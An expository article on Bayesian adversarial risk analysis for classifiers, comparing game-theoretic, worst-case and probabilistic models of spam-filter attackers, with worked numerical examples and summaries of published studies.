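# Bayesian modelling of uncertain attackers in adversarial machine learning and robust classification

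## Classifiers, attackers and uncertainty about them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that face people who tamper with their data. Its most common subject is the classifier, a program that assigns a label to an input: spam or legitimate to an email, fraudulent or honest to a card payment, one of ten digits to a scanned character. Engineers fit a classifier to past examples and usually assume that future inputs will come from the same source. This assumption can fail when people respond to the classifier. If one huge transfer sets off an alarm, for example, a fraudster can learn to send many small ones, so later payments differ from the training data. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that statistical methods for data that drift over time do not cover this case, because they let the source of the data change, but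 not in response to the classifier.

The defender, who runs the classifier, has to guess what the attacker, who alters data to mislead it, will do. She seldom knows his goals, how much money or effort his changes take, or how much he has found out about her system. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) represents this uncertainty with probabilities. It is decision analysis for one party in a conflict, who models the opponent's decision problem to estimate how likely each of the opponent's choices is.

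### Classification as a decision

Write x for the features of an input, the measurements that the classifier works from, and y for its true label. For an email, x might be a row of zeros and ones that records which words from a fixed list occur in the message, and y is either spam or legitimate. The defender sees x and has to act without seeing y. She needs two things: a probability p(y|x) for each possible label, and a utility u(ŷ, y), a number for how good or bad it is to answer ŷ when the truth is y. She then gives the answer ŷ that has the highest expected utility,

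Σ_y u(ŷ, y) p(y|x).

If every right answer is worth 1 and every wrong one 0, this rule picks the most probable label. Mistakes are rarely equally bad, though. Dalvi and colleagues gave a correct answer a utility of 1, a missed spam message −1, and a legitimate message lost to the filter −10, −100 or −1,000 in different runs. With these utilities, the defender should block a message only if its probability of being spam exceeds about 85%, 98% or 99.8%, respectively. An attacker therefore only has to bring that probability below the threshold, even if the message still looks more likely to be spam than not.

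The probabilities p(y|x) come from a model with parameters β, such as the rates at which particular words turn up in spam. A Bayesian starts with a prior p(β), her probabilities for the parameters before she sees any data. The training data T then lead her to the posterior p(β|T), which is proportional to p(β) p(T|β): parameter values that made the data likely gain weight and the others lose it. To label a new input she does not pick one best value of β. She averages the model's answers over all values, each weighted by its posterior probability, and the result is the predictive distribution

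p(y|x, T) = ∫ p(y|x, β) p(β|T) dβ.

Suppose a word occurs in three of the first four spam messages, a rate of 75%. A defender who began with every rate equally likely, and who averages over all possible rates, should put the chance that the next spam message contains the word at 67%, because lower rates are still plausible after only four messages. After 300 out of 400, her figure is 74.9%, and the prior hardly matters. With a neural network, which may have millions of parameters, nobody can compute the integral exactly. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, notes that in complex settings an analyst can sometimes find only an approximation to the posterior's highest point, and then uses that single value of β.

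The predictive distribution accounts for uncertainty about β, but it assumes that the new input arose in the same way as the training data. An attacker changes how the input arises, so ordinary Bayesian prediction gives no guarantee against attacks, however well the defender carries it out. The calculation also has to include the attacker's behaviour as an uncertain quantity.

### What a small change can do

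The best-known demonstrations use images. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained a fairly simple neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99% of them correctly. When they altered the images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), accuracy fell to 62%. In their example, an altered 2 still looks like a 2 to a person, but the network now classifies it as a 7.

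FGSM takes a single step. The attacker computes how the network's error on an image would respond to a slight change in each pixel. He needs only the sign of each response, that is, whether brightening or darkening the pixel raises the error. He then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)),

where L is the network's error and x' the altered image. No pixel moves by more than ε, which is why a person barely notices. The network's error nonetheless rises, because hundreds of tiny shifts (an MNIST image has 784 pixels) all push the same way.

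This was already a teaching example in 2020. The attack dates from 2014, and by 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues had argued that projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step many times and pulls the image back whenever it strays beyond a set distance from the original, was the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. The figure of 62% depends on ε, which Rios Insua and colleagues do not state. They used the example to point out that an attacker needs the network's architecture and weights to compute those gradients, and they doubt that attackers often have them.

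### What attackers want, know and can alter

To predict an attack, a defender must first consider its purpose. Most work on ARA for classifiers concerns integrity violations, in which the attacker wants particular bad items accepted, such as his own spam or fraudulent payments. In an availability violation, he tries to cause so many errors that the defender has to switch the system off. In a privacy violation, he tries to extract information about the system. A spammer has no motive to alter other people's legitimate mail, so a defender who assumes an integrity violation can treat all legitimate messages as unaltered and model changes only to the spam. The assumption fails if a rival wants her filter to block genuine customer mail.

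A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker has something in between, such as the training data without the fitted model. Rios Insua and colleagues compare a white-box attack to a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees her move, and a black-box attack to one in which both sides in effect move at once. They consider the grey box the usual case in security and say that attackers other than insiders almost never have perfect knowledge.

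The argument for ARA depends heavily on that last judgement, which is open to question. Anyone can study a model whose weights its developer has published, and an attacker who starts out ignorant of a classifier may not stay ignorant. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examines how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. It gives efficient procedures for linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score over the features, and tests them on real spam data. A defender who relies on secrecy would have to ask how many queries her system will answer before an attacker has learned enough to defeat it.

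Attackers also differ in what they can change. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input submitted for classification, as with the doctored digits. In a poisoning attack, he alters the training data and so damages the model that the defender later fits to it. Some attackers can do more than alter data. A spammer who doubles his output, for example, raises the proportion of spam in the mail without rewording any message. Rios Insua and colleagues class him as a structural attacker.

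### From games to adversarial risk analysis

Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington first gave the problem a systematic form. They described classification as a game in which the defender gains utility from correct labels and the attacker gains utility when a malicious item passes. The attacker also loses utility with every change he makes to the item, so he stops once the disguise would lose him more than success would gain. The textbook solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side does better by changing its own alone. This was in general infeasible to compute, since even ten yes-or-no features allow 2^1024 different classifiers. They instead worked through a sequence of moves in which the defender fits an ordinary filter, the attacker finds his best reply to it, and the defender then fits the best filter against that reply.

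An ordinary spam filter and one designed to anticipate the spammer were tested on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The ordinary filter, naive Bayes, estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and multiplies these rates as if words occurred independently. It missed 94 of the spam messages, and all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message. The second filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

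The recovery is almost complete because the defender knows the spammer's costs, gains and method exactly, and the spammer knows hers. Game theorists call this common knowledge: each party knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely to hold in practice. They thought each side could usually make a rough guess about the other, and left imprecise knowledge to future work.

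Statisticians already had a way to reason from rough guesses. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, examined how game theory changes if probability is a person's degree of belief. A player can then assign probabilities to the opponent's moves and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Howard Raiffa took a similar approach in the same year. The economist John Harsanyi immediately objected, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that giving up game theory's solution concepts discards important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when players are not fully rational, the theory helps a player form sensible expectations.

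Harsanyi's objection applies to a player whose beliefs about the opponent have no basis. ARA partly answers it by giving her a procedure for forming those beliefs, which the earlier proposal lacked. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced the method under that name in 2009, in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. The defender assumes that the attacker maximises his own expected utility, so she still uses the information that he is rational. She does not claim to know his utilities and probabilities. Instead, she puts distributions over them and derives a distribution over his choices. Counterterrorism was among the early applications.

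*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) brought ARA to classifiers. It took up the spam problem of Dalvi and colleagues but dropped the assumption of common knowledge. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) recast the defence so that it mainly requires the ability to simulate the original inputs that could lie behind an observed one, and proposed a version for larger models. Rios Insua co-wrote both papers and the 2020 overview, and co-supervised Gallego Alcalá's thesis. Much of the evidence for ARA in classification thus comes from one group of collaborators in Madrid, whose members both designed and tested the defences, though the kinds of attack they used, such as adding innocent words to spam, came from earlier work by others.

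### Averaging over the attack

Let d stand for the defender's decision, such as which classifier to run, and a for the attack. Let ψ(d, a) be the utility that she expects if she does d and he does a, averaged over whatever else is left to chance. ARA then recommends the decision

d* = arg max_d ∫ ψ(d, a) p(a|d) da,

where p(a|d) is the probability, in her judgement, that he will choose attack a if she has chosen defence d. In words, she works out how well each defence would do against each attack, weights the results by how likely each attack is, and takes the defence with the best average. The usual game-theoretic solution differs in that common knowledge puts the whole weight on the attacker's best reply, and a worst-case analysis drops the weights and prepares for the most harmful attack.

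The probability of an attack, p(a|d), has to depend on the defence, as a hypothetical example shows. One spam filter classifies 95% of messages correctly when nobody tampers with them and 60% when a spammer does. A second, cruder filter classifies 88% and 84% correctly. If the defender puts the chance of tampering at 20% for both filters, the first is slightly better on average, with 88% against 87.2%. But a spammer who can see that the first filter is easy to fool has more reason to attack it. If the chance is 50% for the first filter and 10% for the second, the averages become 77.5% and 87.6%, and the second filter is better. The defender cannot simply estimate these probabilities from past attack frequencies, because those reflect the filters she used to run.

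The formula's result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities put into it. If the defender gives no weight to the attack that occurs, the averaging does nothing to protect her from it. She obtains p(a|d) by solving the attacker's decision problem many times with different guesses at his aims and beliefs, of which his beliefs about her are the hardest to guess.

The defender often has to apply the same idea after any tampering is over, when the classifier is already running and a message x' arrives. She does not know the original message x, so she averages over the originals that might have produced x', including x' itself. In Gallego Alcalá's notation, a defender who ignores the attacker computes p(y|X = x'), the probability of each label for a message originally written as x'. One who accounts for the attacker computes p(y|X' = x'), the probability of each label given that she received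 x'. If an email offers cheap loans and ends with a paragraph about conference deadlines, the first calculation counts that paragraph as a sign of honest mail. The second gives it less weight, because a spammer might well have added it.

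## Known, worst-case and uncertain attackers compared

A defender who averages over the possible originals of a message must decide how much weight to give each possible attack. Game theory, worst-case analysis and ARA weight the attacks differently, and an example of a small mail filter with invented numbers shows when the difference matters.

The filter checks only whether the words "prize" and "meeting" occur in a message. Of all incoming mail, 40% is spam. Before any tampering, spam and legitimate mail divide up as follows:

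| Words in the message | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| both | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| neither | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "meeting" only | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Spammers can change a message only by adding the word "meeting", and a share q of those whose message contains only "prize" add it. Nobody alters legitimate mail.

Suppose a message arrives with both words. It may be legitimate mail, spam that always had both words, or spam that began with "prize" alone. The weight on spam is 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.6q), and the weight on legitimate mail is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Out of every 100 incoming messages, 9 are legitimate and contain both words, and between 4 and 28 are spam with both words, depending on q. If blocking legitimate mail and letting spam through are equally bad, the defender should block the message when q is above about 0.21.

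### An attacker with known aims

Most game-theoretic work assumes common knowledge, so the defender can repeat the attacker's search for the cheapest disguise. In the sequence of moves that Dalvi and colleagues worked through, she does this for every original x. She then knows the message A(x) that he will turn it into, and the probability that a spam message reaches her as x' is

p(x'|spam) = Σ p(x|spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x'.

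Each original message is either included in this sum or left out. The ordinary filter in the example blocks messages with "prize" alone, because 24 in every 100 incoming messages are spam of this kind and only 3 are legitimate. It delivers messages with both "prize" and "meeting", because without tampering 4 are spam and 9 are legitimate. When all spammers have the same known costs, q is either 1 or 0. They all add "meeting" (q = 1) if adding a word costs them less than delivery earns them, and none do (q = 0) if it costs more. At q = 1, 28 of the messages with both words are spam and 9 are legitimate, so the defender blocks them.

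Even a defender who fully knows the attacker may recover only part of the loss an attack causes. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer who replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 of the 481 spam messages. A filter designed to account for these substitutions still missed 164, while the ordinary filter missed 94 when there was no attack.

The attacker can also adapt to the new filter. Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds in which the spammer could only add words, and the defender's average utility ended up alternating between two values. Once the spammer had added certain innocent words to most of his messages, a newly fitted filter no longer treated those words as signs of legitimate mail. He stopped adding them, the next filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again, and he resumed adding them.

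The same cycle occurs with the small filter. When every spammer with a "prize" message adds "meeting", any message with "prize" alone must be legitimate, so the defender's best reply is to deliver those messages and block the ones with both words. The spammers then stop adding "meeting", and the new filter lets through 24 spam messages in every 100 incoming messages. The defender's best reply is then to return to the ordinary filter.

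She can escape the cycle by choosing a filter with his reply already in mind. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a choice, and a follower sees it and responds. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied the idea to classifiers. Write w for the filter's parameters, T for the training data and T' for what the attacker would turn those data into. Let c_D and c_A be the defender's and the attacker's costs. The defender solves

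w* = arg min_w max_{T' ∈ R(w)} c_D(w, T'), where R(w) = arg min_{T'} c_A(w, T').

R(w) contains the replies that minimise the attacker's objective once he has seen w. The maximum matters only when several replies suit him equally well, in which case she assumes that he picks the one that hurts her most. His objective includes a penalty for moving messages away from their original form, which Brückner and Scheffer measured by the average squared distance.

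In the example, the defender might compare the ordinary, lenient filter with a strict one that blocks every message containing "prize". Per 100 messages, the lenient filter makes 19 + 24q mistakes and the strict one always makes 24. Spammers who see the lenient filter add "meeting", and the defender makes 43 mistakes, so she should commit to the strict filter. Spammers then have no reason to add "meeting", so 9 of the 13 blocked messages containing both words are legitimate. She still has to block them, because the attack would return if she relaxed the rule.

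Problems of this form, with one optimisation inside another, are hard to solve, even when every objective and constraint is linear. Brückner and Scheffer found a manageable case in which the attacker can move a message to any point in the feature space, is penalised by the squared distance moved, and has a smooth convex loss. The attacker's best response is then to shift each message along the direction of the filter's weights, and solving one equation per message gives the size of the shift. This case is idealised because emails contain only whole words, so a real attacker cannot reach every point in the feature space.

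The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker sees the filter. If neither side sees the other's choice, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair (w*, T*) with

c_D(w*, T*) = min_w c_D(w, T*) and c_A(w*, T*) = min_{T'} c_A(w*, T').

The same two researchers had already studied this case in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), which gave conditions under which exactly one equilibrium exists. Uniqueness matters because, with two equilibria, each side may play its half of a different one, and both may then do arbitrarily badly. The mathematician Christian Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof, which inferred that the sum of two matrices had a certain property because each matrix had it. That does not follow in general. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gave a corrected theorem. Among other conditions,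 it requires smooth, convex losses, which a filter that simply blocks or delivers does not have. The small mail filter has no equilibrium in fixed choices if adding a word costs the spammers something, but less than delivery earns them.

Brückner and colleagues state that their solution requires both sides to act at the same time, know both cost functions and all the available choices, and minimise their own costs. There must also be a single equilibrium. If the attacker can probe the filter, the two sides no longer act at the same time, and the Stackelberg model fits better. But Brückner and colleagues consider that model usually too pessimistic, since mail providers and card companies do not publish full descriptions of their defences.

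### The greatest possible harm

A defender who does not want to guess at the attacker's aims can ignore them. She then chooses the filter whose worst outcome is least bad:

w* = arg min_w max_{T'} c_D(w, T').

The attacker's costs c_A enter this formula only by limiting the alterations she considers. This is the minimax rule, which amounts to a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020), in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, note that adversarial training has this form, with the maximum taken over all changes to an input within a set distance.

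Minimax is the right strategy against an opponent whose only aim is to hurt the defender, but few attackers of classifiers have only that aim. Brückner and colleagues point out that a fraudster's goal of making money from stolen account details is not the exact opposite of a mail provider's goal of catching spam without losing legitimate messages. They call the minimax assumption "overly pessimistic" when the two sides' goals are not directly opposed.

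Some evidence suggests that spam filters perform worse when they assume a worst-case sender instead of a self-interested one. Brückner and Scheffer compared several filters on four collections of real email, each with between 75,000 and 170,000 messages. They trained the filters on 400 messages at a time from the oldest 4,000 in each collection and tested them on later mail, split into 20 consecutive batches. They scored each filter by combining the share of spam it caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam. Over the 80 batches, a Stackelberg filter that assumed self-interested senders did significantly better than the worst-case version in 48 and significantly worse in 9. The Nash filter did better than the worst-case version in 57 and worse in 2.

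The Stackelberg filter's margin over an earlier worst-case method was much smaller, at 30 wins to 18 losses, so some of the first gap may come from how Brückner and Scheffer built their worst-case filter. The Stackelberg and Nash filters were about equal, at 16 wins to 14. The test is also doubtful evidence about attackers, because the senders of these emails were not responding to any of the filters tested. The results measure how well each filter coped with changes in spam over the years. On the one collection that covered only about three months, most of the methods, including those that ignore attackers, performed about equally well.

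In the mail example, minimax and the Stackelberg game both choose the strict filter, which makes 24 mistakes in 100 whatever the spammers do, while the lenient one may make 43. The defender doesn't need probabilities for the spammers' behaviour to get this guarantee, but she does need a list of the changes they can make, and the answer depends heavily on that list. If she allows that spammers could turn any message into any other, every filter that delivers at least one kind of message could let through all the spam. The best she can then guarantee is 40 mistakes in 100, by delivering everything.

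### Probabilities in place of known aims

Between full knowledge and the worst case lies a defender who knows something about the attacker's aims, but not everything. Harsanyi gave game theorists a way to handle this. Each side has a type, τ_D or τ_A, which stands for its private information and determines its utilities and beliefs. Each side knows its own type, and both start from the same probabilities π(τ_D, τ_A) for the types, known as a common prior. A strategy now says what each type would do. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, the defender's choice d*(τ_D) maximises

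∫ ψ_D(d, a*(τ_A), τ_D) π(τ_A|τ_D) dτ_A

for each of her types, where ψ_D is her expected utility, and the attacker's strategy a* meets the corresponding condition for each of his.

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied a Bayesian game to regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a label. The learner has a prior over the adversary's goals. They identified conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium, and compared the resulting model with the Nash and minimax solutions and with ordinary regression. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, describe this approach as a more general alternative to minimax that has seen limited use, partly because its equilibria are hard to compute.

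ARA also puts probabilities on the attacker's aims, but it does not assume that he shares them. Naveiro and colleagues give the defender's rule for a filter that only spammers try to evade. On receiving x', she picks the label ŷ that maximises

u(ŷ, spam) p(spam) Σ_x p(x'|x, spam) p(x|spam) + u(ŷ, legitimate) p(legitimate) p(x'|legitimate).

The sum runs over every original that could have become x', each weighted by the probability that the attacker would make that particular change. Common knowledge is the special case in which each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. In the mail example the sum has two terms: 0.1 for spam that always had both words, and 0.6q for spam that gained one. The probability q that a spammer adds the missing word can take any value from 0 to 1, and it comes from a model of the spammers' decision problem.

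The spam weight rises linearly with q, so a defender who is unsure of q needs only its average. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that every spammer has learned the trick and a 75% chance that none has. The average is 0.25, which puts 10 spam messages against 9 legitimate ones. If blocking a legitimate message is as bad as delivering spam, she should block the message, even though she thinks it more likely that no spammer has learned the trick. A defender who acted only on the most likely case would deliver it.

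Rios Insua and his co-authors regard the common prior as unrealistic in security, where each side tries to hide what it knows. A game theorist can reply that the prior is a modelling device, not a claim that spammers and mail providers have agreed on probabilities. It lets the analyst include the defender's uncertainty and still find strategies that are best responses to each other. But if the defender uses her own beliefs as the common prior, she also assumes that the attacker knows those beliefs and uses them to predict what she will do. Whether this matters depends on how much his attack changes with what he expects of her. A spammer who adds the same ten innocent words to every message, whatever the filter does, would be modelled the same way with or without this assumption.

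ARA has a corresponding weakness. To predict an attacker who cannot see her filter, the defender must model his beliefs about it, which may depend on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest that she stop at the level where she has no more information and use a spread-out distribution there. An equilibrium model doesn't need a stopping point, because each side's beliefs about the other are correct by definition. The ARA defender has to judge where to stop, and two reasonable analysts could choose differently.

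### What the attacker can see

The appropriate calculation also depends on what the attacker knows before acting. Rios Insua and colleagues give both a game-theoretic and an ARA solution for white-box, black-box and grey-box attackers.

For a white-box attacker the model is sequential, and he sees the defender's choice d before he chooses a. With ψ_A and ψ_D for the two sides' expected utilities, the game-theoretic solution is

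a*(d) = arg max_a ψ_A(d, a), then d* = arg max_d ψ_D(d, a*(d)).

In the game, the attacker sees the defender's decision d, so he doesn't need to know her aims, but she must know his to predict his reply a*(d). In adversarial risk analysis (ARA), she replaces that single reply with a distribution p(a|d) and averages over it. The result need not be an equilibrium of the game, because ARA starts from different information.

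Rios Insua and colleagues treat a black-box attack as a simultaneous game. The attacker has not seen d, so the defender's probabilities for his attack cannot vary with it, and she maximises

∫ ψ_D(d, a) π_D(a) da,

where π_D(a) is her probability for attack a. This match is questionable. By their own definition a black-box attacker can submit inputs and see the answers, and Brückner and Scheffer say that probing of this kind breaks the assumption of simultaneous moves. Someone who has sent a filter thousands of test messages may know it nearly as well as if he had seen the code, and the defender would then do better to use the sequential model.

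A grey-box attacker sees the defender's decision but not some private information v on which she based it. She might, for example, have set her blocking threshold after reading complaints from her users, which he has never seen. Game theorists treat this as a signalling game, because her choice may reveal something about v. In ARA, she computes

ψ_D(d, v) = ∫ ψ_D(d, a, v) p_D(a|d) da

and picks the best d for the v that she knows. Her own utility depends on v, but her probabilities for his attack depend only on d, since he cannot react to what he does not know. He can still draw conclusions about v from seeing d, so to predict him she has to estimate what he would infer.

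In the mail example, these differences all affect q. If the lenient filter is in use and spammers can read its code, q should be close to 1 unless adding a word is expensive for them. If they must use trial and error, q depends on how many have discovered so far that "meeting" works.

### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose now that losing an honest message is three times as bad as receiving a spam message, instead of equally bad. For a message with both words, the defender then compares the spam weight with 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, and the threshold for q rises from 0.21 to about 0.96.

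| Share q who add "meeting" | Spam weight | Equal costs (against 0.09) | Blocking honest mail three times as bad (against 0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | deliver | deliver |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | deliver | deliver |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | block | deliver |
| 1 | 0.28 | block | block |

With the higher penalty for lost mail, a defender who assumes that every spammer attacks blocks the message, because her expected loss is 0.27 if she blocks it and 0.28 if she delivers it. If only half of them attack, delivering it would have reduced her expected loss to 0.16. A defender who sets q at 0.5 delivers the message, and if every spammer attacks, her expected loss is 0.28 instead of 0.27. Her mistake adds 0.01 to the expected loss, while the cautious defender's adds 0.11.

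If the defender reconsiders the whole filter, the minimax choice becomes having no filter at all. The loss, measured in missed spam messages per 100 incoming, is now 48 for the strict filter and up to 49 for the lenient one, compared with 40 for delivering everything. But the lenient filter's loss is below 40 as long as q stays below about 0.63, and at q = 0.5 it is 37. A defender with good reason to think that many spammers have not learned the trick should therefore keep the lenient filter.

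A bad guess about the attacker can be far more harmful when the two mistakes count equally. A defender who puts q at 0.1 expects to lose 0.064 by delivering the message and 0.09 by blocking it, so she delivers it. If every spammer in fact attacks, she loses 0.28 instead of 0.09, and 28 spam messages in every 100 incoming messages get through. A defender who always blocks messages with both words can also be wrong, but even if nobody attacks, she loses 0.09 instead of 0.04. A defender with little evidence about the spammers can reasonably choose minimax here, since it protects her from bad estimates of q.

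## Predicting how an attacker will change an input

In the mail example, how the defender should treat a message with both words depended on q, the share of spammers with a "prize" message who add "meeting". She could guess q directly, but in ARA she derives it from a model of the spammer's decision.

### The attacker's decision

The attacker holds an item x with label y. He leaves legitimate items alone, so the defender sets p(x'|x, legitimate) to 1 for x' = x and to 0 for everything else. If the item is spam, he can send it as it is or turn it into another version x'. Let g be what a delivered message earns him, c(x, x') what the change costs him, and s(x') the probability, in his opinion, that x' passes the filter. He sends the version with the highest value of

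g · s(x') − c(x, x').

The attacker's confidence in s(x') does not affect this choice. A spammer who is sure that half of all such messages get through expects to earn the same from sending one as a spammer who thinks it equally likely that all or none of them do.

If the attacker knows the filter exactly, s(x') is always 0 or 1, and he only has to find the cheapest version that passes. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues write his problem in terms of log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a message's probability of being spam to its probability of being legitimate. He looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the log odds down to the blocking threshold or below. In the small filter, when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is zero. A message with "prize" alone is eight times as likely to be spam as legitimate, so its log odds are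 2.08. Adding "meeting" lowers them by 2.89, so the message passes.

### The share of spammers who add a word

Suppose now that neither side knows everything. Let s₀ be the spammer's believed chance of passing with "prize" alone, and s₁ his chance once he has added "meeting". He adds the word if g · s₁ − c > g · s₀, which is the same as

c/g < s₁ − s₀.

The attacker uses the word if its cost c, as a fraction of the gain g from a delivered message, is less than the rise he expects in his chance of delivery. If the defender knows that he expects a rise of 0.5 but knows nothing about the cost, she might treat every value of c/g from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Half of these values are below 0.5, so the probability q that he uses the word is 0.5.

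She may also be unsure of his belief. If the rise he expects could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, q is still 0.5, because with these costs the chance that he attacks equals the rise itself, and its average is 0.5. The spread matters once the word is cheaper:

| Cost of the word as a fraction of the gain | He expects a rise of exactly 0.5 | He expects a rise between 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| anywhere from 0 to 1 | q = 0.50 | q = 0.50 |
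| anywhere from 0 to 0.5 | q = 1.00 | q = 0.85 |

In the bottom row, a spammer who expects a rise above 0.5 adds the word whatever it costs, so greater optimism cannot make him more likely to add it. Some spammers who expect a smaller rise do not add it. A defender who used only the average of the spammer's possible beliefs would therefore wrongly conclude that every spammer attacks. This would change her verdict if losing honest mail is three times as bad as receiving spam.

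### Simulating the choice

With one possible change, pencil and paper are enough. The spam data that Naveiro and colleagues used record the presence or absence of 54 words, so a spammer who may add one word has up to 55 versions to compare, each with its own chance of passing. They therefore simulate him. For an original message x, the computer draws gains, costs and beliefs from the defender's distributions, finds the version that is best for a spammer with those numbers, and records it. After K draws,

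p(x'|x, spam) ≈ (number of draws in which he chooses x') / K.

This is the attack distribution, and the estimate approaches the defender's exact probability as K grows. With K = 1,000, an estimate near 0.5 is typically off by one or two percentage points. Rare choices are a bigger problem, because a version that the spammer would pick once in 2,000 draws has a 61% chance of never appearing in 1,000, and the defender would then treat it as impossible. Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding one imaginary choice of every version to the counts. This works when there are few versions, but if the spammer may add up to two words, a message with none of the 54 words has 1,486 possible versions, and the imaginary choices would outnumber the 1,000 sampled ones.

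The defender's distributions in the spam tests were narrow. She assumed that the spammer would gain about 5 from a delivered message and lose about 5 from a blocked one, each with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and would lose between 0.4 and 0.6 by adding a word. The first two amounts follow gamma distributions, which cover positive numbers and which an analyst can specify with a mean and a variance. The simulated spammer gained exactly 5 from a delivered message and lost exactly 0.5 by adding a word, the centres of her distributions. She therefore practically knew his aims and was seriously unsure only about his beliefs.

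Naveiro and colleagues also assumed that the spammer likes risk. His utility is exp(ρ · (gain − cost)), with ρ between 0.4 and 0.6 in the defender's model, so each extra unit of winnings adds more utility than the last. With their central values, he adds a word only if it multiplies his chance of passing by at least about 1.28. A spammer who cared only about average earnings would add it for any rise above five percentage points. If a message already has a 50% chance of passing, the word must raise that chance to 64% for the risk-seeking spammer, but only to 55% for the other.

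In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020), Gallego and colleagues instead scale the attacker's utilities from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best. They can do this because the scale of utility is arbitrary, and it lets the defender describe the utilities with Beta distributions, which cover the numbers from 0 to 1. Their model includes no separate cost for altering an item. Rios Insua and colleagues also treat this cost as negligible, and in their spam example they limit the attacker to changing at most two words.

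When the model leaves out the cost of changing a message, a delivery is worth the same to the spammer whatever the wording. Any spammer who prefers delivery to blocking then picks the version he thinks is most likely to pass, however much he stands to earn. The prediction therefore depends on his beliefs and on the list of changes that the defender allows, but not on his utilities. In the small filter, every spammer who thinks that "meeting" helps at all would add it.

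### The attacker's view of the filter

The beliefs s(x') depend on what the spammer thinks the filter does, and so on whether he thinks the defender expects him to tamper.

In the small filter, suppose he takes the probability that she would give to a message being spam as his chance of being blocked. If he thinks that she ignores tampering, he expects 89% for "prize" alone and 31% for both words. Adding "meeting" then raises his chance of passing by 0.58, and if c/g is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, q is 0.58. But a spammer who expects her to have worked this out will also expect her to distrust messages with both words. By his reckoning, she would put their spam probability at 67%, and that of "prize" alone at 77%, since some of that spam has moved. The word now gains him only 0.10. Continuing in this way gives:

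| Share of attackers that he thinks she assumes | Resulting q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 0.19 | 0.38 |

The swings shrink, and q settles near 0.30, where the share the attacker thinks the defender assumes equals the share that results. This is the game-theoretic equilibrium. If an ARA defender stops earlier, her verdict can depend on where she stops. For example, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her threshold is 0.21, which lies between the first two values of q, so stopping at the first gives a different verdict from stopping at the second.

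Naveiro and colleagues describe this hierarchy but work out only its first stage. They give the spammer's belief about each version a Beta distribution centred on the defender's own probability that the version is spam. To compute that probability, they add up all the spam that could have become x', as if every spammer who could produce x' did so. In the small filter, this gives 76% for both words and 89% for "prize" alone, so adding the other word raises the spammer's chance of passing by 0.13. Gallego and colleagues centre the belief on the output of the defender's classifier, averaged over inputs close to x'. This roughly imitates a defender who suspects that x' began as something slightly different.

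Treating the probability that a message is spam as the probability that the filter blocks it is a simplification that can mislead. If the defender blocks only messages with a spam probability above 85%, a message at 70% always gets through. The modelled spammer, however, expects the filter to block it 70% of the time, so he may disguise it when a better-informed spammer would know he didn't need to.

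A defender with no information about the spammer's beliefs could assume, in the small filter, that his estimate of each version's chance of passing is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the others. With the same costs as before, this still gives a definite prediction about his behaviour, with q equal to one sixth. The value is low because a spammer with such random beliefs has only an even chance of thinking that the word helps at all, and even then he often expects too little benefit to justify the cost.

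The variance of the Beta distribution expresses how unsure the defender is about the spammer's beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues cap it to keep the distribution from piling up at both ends, which would mean that the spammer is sure either that his message will pass or that it will fail. They tried values from 1% to 90% of the cap, and Gallego and colleagues used 10%. For a belief centred on 0.5, 10% of the cap gives a standard deviation of about 0.09. The cap falls steeply towards the ends of the scale, and at a centre of 0.99 even the full cap allows a standard deviation of only 0.01. When the defender's classifier is almost certain that a message is spam, the model therefore gives almost no probability to the spammer wrongly thinking it will pass, though a badly informed spammer may well think so.

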